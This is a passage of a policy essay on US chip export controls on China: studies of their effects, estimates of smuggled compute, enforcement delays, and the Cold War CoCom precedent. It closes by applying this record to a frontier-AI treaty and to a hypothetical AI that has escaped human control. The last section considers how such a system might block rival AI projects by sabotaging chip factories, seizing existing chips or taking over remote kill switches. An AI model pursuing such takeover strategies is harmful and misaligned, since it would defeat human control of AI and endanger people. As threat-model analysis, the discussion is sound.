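Studies of the Entity List disagree. The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with similar firms that stayed off it. The listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. That may explain much of why the results differ from those for the 2007 rule, since the Entity List disrupted research partnerships as well as purchases.

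The two studies agree about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, although it fell in the fields that use it. The rise fits the experience of China's toolmakers, whose customers lost access to some foreign tools.

Two other studies find that being put on the US Entity List increased innovation among the listed firms themselves. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) used data on publicly traded companies in China from 2017 to 2022 and found that listing raised research spending and patent applications, mainly where competition was intense and production was expensive. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listed manufacturers' research intensity rose by 16.58% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies.

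The second result may reflect lower revenue rather than more research spending. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue. If that is the measure here, a 14% fall in revenue would produce the whole increase even if research spending stayed the same. A fall that large is plausible. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from the American research organisation MITRE, found that revenue fell by 58% on average across 149 listed firms. Employment fell by 33% and assets by 36%.

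In MITRE's sample, revenue fell faster at electronics and computer firms than at other firms. The sample includes only firms that reported their finances for at least three years after listing, so it may miss those that closed. The study also doesn't measure innovation or the effects of controls on particular products. Its results still make it unlikely that listing helps the listed company, though they don't settle whether it helps the company's Chinese suppliers.

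The controls brought Chinese suppliers new customers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a New York Federal Reserve paper, found that Chinese firms under US controls replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. These firms' existing suppliers from other countries also earned more. American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any US control list, which gave those customers a reason to look for Chinese suppliers before they needed them. The affected American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value.

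*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American companies' patent applications in China also fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, compared with other fields. Companies usually file patents where they expect to sell, so the drop probably reflects shrinking business there. A smaller American presence leaves Chinese competitors more room but less foreign technology to learn from.

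These studies support the idea that restrictions move orders and research towards Chinese suppliers, but none of them measures how the 2022 chip rules affected China's output of advanced chips. Whether Chinese suppliers can make the products their customers have lost access to depends a great deal on the product.

### Chips and machines

Bonnet and colleagues come closest to testing the effects of the recent rules, and they analyze chips and machines separately. They used monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports to China of products covered by four rounds of US controls with other trade flows.

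| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| American chips | down 21% |
| American chipmaking machines | no statistically significant change |
| Other countries' chips | no statistically significant change on average |
| Other countries' chipmaking machines | up 66% |

The fall in American chip exports is only weakly statistically significant, and by one estimate is about what an export tax of 4% to 7% would cause. This average may understate how much the controls pushed Chinese chip designers, because the trade categories mix AI chips with every other kind. Exports of the best AI chips could have stopped almost completely while the average fell only modestly.

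The loss of foreign chips helps Chinese designers more in AI than in other kinds of chips. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled a complete end to American chip sales to China for ITIF, a Washington think tank. In the model, American firms lost about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and mainland Chinese firms gained only $9 billion. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms took most of the rest. Those firms have few AI chips to offer, and the foreign direct product rule covers chips that TSMC makes for designers anywhere. Chinese buyers of AI chips can therefore legally turn only to Chinese suppliers and whatever foreign chips Washington still permits.

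The controls on chip sales probably sped up the design of Chinese AI chips and the software for them. They did not directly harm Chinese factories, and they gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia chips. This is the strongest part of the claim that the controls backfired, but it leaves out the restrictions on what Huawei can buy to build its chips.

One set of US rules creates Huawei's demand, and another limits its supply. Most of its Ascend chips that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still depend on foreign memory. Without the memory rule of December 2024, Huawei could have ordered from Samsung for as long as Samsung would sell. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had reportedly begun making an older generation of HBM in 2024, before that rule took effect, so the rule can't have started CXMT's effort, although Chinese firms had months of warning that it was coming.

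The controls on machines also increased other countries' exports of machines to China by about $11 billion a year. Exports rose 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan. The rise became clear about eight months after each round of controls and lasted. Chinese factories were apparently stocking up before US allies tightened their own controls. For a time, the controls may therefore have increased the amount of foreign equipment in Chinese factories.

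That estimate can't separate the effect of the controls from that of anything else that raised China's demand for chipmaking machines in the same months, and the new factories of 2023 would have needed machines even without the controls. Chinese factories would probably also have made some of the purchases later. Either way, the situation differs from 2007, when Chinese firms lost the restricted goods and could not fully replace them. For most of 2023 and 2024, factories that could still buy Japanese and Dutch machines had less reason to struggle with Chinese ones.

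Chinese chip factories now have more reason to buy Chinese tools, and the country's toolmakers are probably further along than they would have been without the controls. The benefit to chipmakers is less clear, since TrendForce's analysts still regard lithography as the main obstacle to advanced production. Chinese designers are working on chips more advanced than the country's factories can readily make. Dishan Technology, a Shanghai start-up, says it is developing a 2 nm AI chip, but TrendForce doubts that it could easily find a Chinese foundry to make it.

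The same shortage weakens Huang's argument that selling more American chips would slow Huawei down. While Huawei sells everything it can make, an H200 mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. Once Huawei had chips left over, each imported chip could replace an order that would have brought it revenue and bug reports.

The claim that the controls sped up China's chip industry could still come true for manufacturing in the 2030s, if Chinese scanners become good enough to replace ASML's. But without the US and allied controls, China could have bought ASML's machines years earlier and would have gained experience using them. The controls have probably brought forward the date when China can make advanced chips without foreign help, but delayed the date when it can make them in large numbers.

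## What the record shows about other attempts to deny computing power

People cite the controls on China as evidence about very different projects, such as a treaty that would limit frontier AI everywhere, or a hypothetical attempt by a hostile AI system to stop people from building rivals to it. But the controls are a single case, and their record is useful for judging another project only where the aim, the means and the target are similar.

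### How much the smuggled chips could train

Smuggling shows how much the aim matters. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which hardly changes China's position relative to the United States. It matters much more for absolute denial. Suppose one developer had all these chips for 90 days:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed × seconds

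660,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷

The second number is the H100's 16-bit speed, rounded up slightly. The 30% is about what Huawei reached when it trained a model on its own chips.

Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 30% of that peak the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The smuggled chips could do roughly 75 times as much. The 30% assumption hardly affects this ratio because it applies to both figures.

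The same sum gives the number of chips that a developer would need to finish a given run in 90 days.

| Training run | Operations | H100e needed | Compared with all smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 8,600 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 27,000 | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 214,000 | 32% |
| Largest run of 2026 (a guess) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 557,000 | 84% |
| Largest run of 2028 (a forecast) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 8.6 million | 13 times |

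The figure for GPT-4.5 is a low-precision estimate by Epoch AI. The last two rows are inferred from hardware limits and come from Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. They cover only pre-training, and no developer has confirmed them.

The total of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations is an upper bound on what smuggled chips could do in that time, because they have many owners. A buyer with 2,000 H100s, the largest order a Chinese seller described to The New York Times, could complete less than a quarter of GPT-4's training run in 90 days. If the alleged Supermicro diversion delivered about 106,000 H100e and one buyer got them all, that buyer could repeat Grok 4's run in six months. No known scheme was large enough for the biggest runs of 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs.

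Judging relative denial means comparing China's computing power with that of American companies. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original took. That one site therefore has roughly as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in China. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, about ten times as many as the Atlanta site.

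An embargo meant to keep China behind can succeed despite smuggling on this scale. But to keep every Chinese developer from training a model like GPT-4 on smuggled chips, Washington would have had to stop nearly 99% of those chips or prevent anyone from collecting 8,600 in one place.

### Whether the embargo was strict enough to be a test

Washington always prohibited smuggling, but other ways for China to get computing power stayed legal until it changed the rules. The table counts from October 2022, except for the H20, which complied with the limits set in October 2023.

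| Gap | When Washington acted | Delay | What China obtained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 chips | October 2023 | 12 months | about 155,000 H100e |
| H20 chips | April 2025, reversed in July | 18 months | about 220,000 H100e |
| Separate stacks of HBM | December 2024 | 26 months | about 13 million stacks |
| Weak checks on foundry customers | January 2025 | 27 months | nearly 3 million Ascend dies |
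| Chips rented in other countries | November 2026 | 49 months | about 1.2 million H100e in large clusters |
| Chips rented inside the United States | Not yet | 50 months by December 2026 | Unknown |

The foundry row partly reflects an enforcement failure, since TSMC already needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. The amounts come from the estimates in earlier sections and are equally uncertain.

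The bureau disputes the 49-month delay for rentals because it now traces much of the ban to its 2023 rule, which would make the delay 12 months. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the new rule as addressing "a gap that allowed foreign users to access computing power". Neither customers nor their lawyers recognised the earlier prohibition, so it did little to limit rentals.

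Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since nobody can anticipate every product chip designers might build to fit a limit. But officials had noticed the rental gap by October 2023, when they asked cloud companies whether to require checks on customers, and they took another 37 months to act. In that time they issued and dropped the diffusion framework. According to National Law Review, the bureau also said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited China's access to such services. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, but it never became law.

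These delays are long for this industry. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months, so 26 months is almost three doublings and 49 months is more than five. This growth also makes an old leak matter less for relative denial. The A800s and H800s were a large addition to China's compute in 2023 but would be a small one now. The memory was more valuable because Huawei could store it and put it in chips for years afterwards.

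Reversals did as much as delays to weaken the embargo. Washington reversed its restrictions on the H20 within three months and later agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. One licensing decision could therefore have outweighed years of restrictions on chipmaking machines, although Washington authorised far fewer chips and not all of those arrived.

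The controls also became a bargaining tool. During its truce with China, the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The remote-access rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

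The sellers had strong reasons to keep selling. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, McGuire notes. Shortly before the new rule, the company told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If an operator with 10,000 H100s applied that share to its chips, it could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, whereas the government's rule requires a licence above 758 chips.

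A leaky embargo held Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's compute, so a stricter one would probably have held it at least that far back. This could be wrong mainly if a stricter embargo had provoked a much larger Chinese effort, but that effort would have to be enormous. McGuire estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's compute. The leaky embargo's failure to stop large training runs is much weaker evidence of what a strict one would have done. It is some evidence of how other governments would behave, since the gaps, reversals and sales came from pressures that most governments with chip companies and trading partners would feel.

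### What made denial easier and harder

Several features of this case helped Washington:

- Very few companies supply the best lithography machines, logic dies and HBM. All of them are in the United States or in friendly countries, and most rely on American technology.
- Chips go out of date quickly, so a country has to keep obtaining new ones.
- Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, as Huawei's Horinger site showed.

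Other features helped China:

- It could afford black-market prices and decades of subsidies, and its government was determined to do without foreign suppliers.
- It had skilled engineers and could hire more. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, note that Chinese recruiters have won over specialists from ASML and TSMC.
- Chips were on sale almost everywhere else, and Chinese companies could buy them through intermediaries or rent them.
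- Beijing could hit back. It controls much of the supply of rare earths, and foreign toolmakers fear losing their Chinese customers.
- Chinese developers could learn from American models, so their own models fell less far behind than their hardware.

The longest earlier attempt to deny computers to a rival was made through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to restrict sales of strategic goods to Communist countries. The committee operated for about 45 years. The attempt had most of the features that help the countries imposing controls and fewer of those that help the target.

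CoCom could not enforce its decisions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a 1979 study for the US Congress, explains that CoCom's members had signed no treaty and had no legal duty to follow its decisions, which had to be unanimous. At first, American aid kept the members cooperating. In 1949, Western Europe received $6.3 billion in aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was worth $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and Washington had lost most of that leverage. It has more leverage over chip suppliers today, because their factories cannot run without American machines and parts.

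Computers were among the items for which CoCom members most often sought exceptions. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, unadjusted for inflation. The United States accounted for about half the exceptions, though it argued for the strictest embargo, because its companies were often the preferred or only suppliers of computers. Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips put Washington in the same position. According to Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States also let Britain sell slower computers to the East, to keep Britain in CoCom, while strictly controlling faster ones.

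Soviet buyers smuggled and copied what they could not import. Time reported that by the mid-1970s the most advanced computers in general use in the Soviet Union were still close copies of a series IBM introduced in 1964. That is a lag of more than ten years. By comparison, Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind Nvidia, and Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones.

It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but later in the article they call its results mixed. They also describe how badly the Soviet Union used the computers it obtained. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all bid against one another for the same IBM machine. Chinese companies and local governments have also stockpiled GPUs inefficiently, but China has competing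 firms, customers abroad and a government that is trying to coordinate purchases.

The Soviet Union, which had a closed economy, fell far behind under an embargo that leaked constantly, while China, with an open economy, fell behind by less under one that also leaked. Two embargoes, both led by the United States, aren't enough to separate the effect of an embargo from that of the target's economy, but the difference is what one would expect if access to foreign markets and talent matters.

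### When the record is a guide

The two embargoes are a fair guide to a new attempt at denial under four conditions:

1. The denier works through the companies that make and sell chips, and most of them obey.
2. It wants to stay ahead and can live with some leakage.
3. It has trade and alliances to protect, so it moves slowly and makes exceptions.
4. The target is a state with money and engineers, and outsiders are willing to sell to it.

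If Washington tried to deny chips to another large rival, all four points would probably apply. A poorer country would struggle more than China to get chips, since it could not pay smugglers' prices or build its own chip industry.

| | US embargo on China | Treaty limiting frontier AI | Hostile AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' position | Mostly obey, under pressure | Obey if their governments do | Among the targets |
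| Leakage it can accept | A few per cent | Very little | Depends on what a rival would need |
| Police in the target country | Do not enforce it | Should enforce it | Oppose it |
| Means | Licences and prosecutions | Inspections, licences and sanctions | Sabotage or other force |

### A treaty that limits frontier AI everywhere

If governments agreed to ban training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of what Grok 4 took, the small number of suppliers would help them as much as it has helped Washington. Governments could register every advanced chip as it left the factory, which would address a weakness of both embargoes. Galeev and Sastry recommend tracking chips for this reason and cite a proposal for a chip registry.

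The aim would be absolute denial, which is much harder. Under the same assumptions as before, a cheat could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with about 43,000 H100e, roughly 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Over a year, it would need about 11,000. The American embargo let through far more than that.

A treaty could not simply ban the chips, because most of them are used for things other than frontier AI development. The leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Inspectors would have to know how the chips were being used, and export controls offer almost no experience of that. The remote-access rule is the first serious attempt, and it regulates who the customer is and how much compute they get. It has no record yet, since companies with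 existing arrangements have until February 2027 to obtain licences.

Counting models would not be much easier than counting chips. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models whose training compute it can estimate, and it warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times as high as projected.

A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, used about a seventeenth of the computing power allowed by the limit assumed here. The treaty's members would have to lower the limit regularly, each time asking companies to give up something that had been legal.

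In other respects a treaty should work better than the embargo. If China had signed one, its police and customs officers would be looking for the dealers who now sell smuggled chips openly. Developers could no longer get around the limits by renting computing power abroad if every country with large data centres had joined. Developers who lag behind would also lose much of the help they now get from distilling frontier models, because those models would no longer be steadily improving.

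Cheating on a treaty would bring a larger reward than smuggling chips does now. A Chinese company that smuggles chips today is trying to keep up with rivals that have many more, but if everyone else obeyed a treaty, a secret cluster of modest size could put its owner in the lead. Each government would know that the others had this incentive, so inspections would have to be good enough to reassure governments as well as catch cheats. The embargo offers little evidence about whether governments could agree on such inspections, because Washington never needed China's consent.

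### A hostile AI system that tries to prevent rivals

Suppose instead that an AI system had escaped human control and wanted to stop people from building a competing one. Someone could argue that it would probably fail, because the most powerful state in the world could not keep China from training strong models, even with nearly every chokepoint on its side. Someone else could argue that it would succeed, because the few factories that make advanced chips would be easy to attack. The record gives limited support to both arguments.

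The most useful evidence for this case is how long a capable country takes to replace a supplier it has lost, because the engineering problem is similar however the supply was cut off. China's EUV project, for example, may not produce working chips until about 2030. If an attack destroyed ASML's factories and the leading chip plants, it would take a similar time to make the best chips again. The delay could be shorter because ASML's engineers would be helping, or longer because other suppliers might also have been destroyed.

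Neither embargo tried to take back computers that the target already had, and cutting off new chips would not remove old ones. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, spread over many countries and owners, and about 43,000 of them are enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The AI system would have to disable or seize most of the existing stock, or watch it closely enough to stop any dangerous use. How much compute a rival would need is unknown, and better methods would keep reducing it.

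The analogy fails mainly because the means differ. Washington's delays came from notice periods, negotiations with allies, lobbying and standards of proof. The investigation of Megaspeed, for example, was in its third year by December 2026 without any announced charges. A system that broke into data centres or sabotaged factories would face none of these obstacles, so the table of delays doesn't show how fast it could act.

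Force would also change the response. China answered the controls with subsidies and smuggling while continuing to trade with the United States. People under attack could cut the power to data centres, including any that the system was running on, and governments could go to war over the rest. Companies such as ASML and TSMC, which have given Washington its leverage, would oppose the system. It might also need them, because until it could make its own chips, destroying the factories would end its own supply along with everyone else's.

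Some measures that would make a treaty work could also help an AI system block its rivals. Inspectors would find it useful to locate every advanced chip and shut down forbidden training runs remotely. But Nvidia's objection to remote kill switches would apply here too, because an AI system that took control of the switches could stop rival projects worldwide without damaging any factories.
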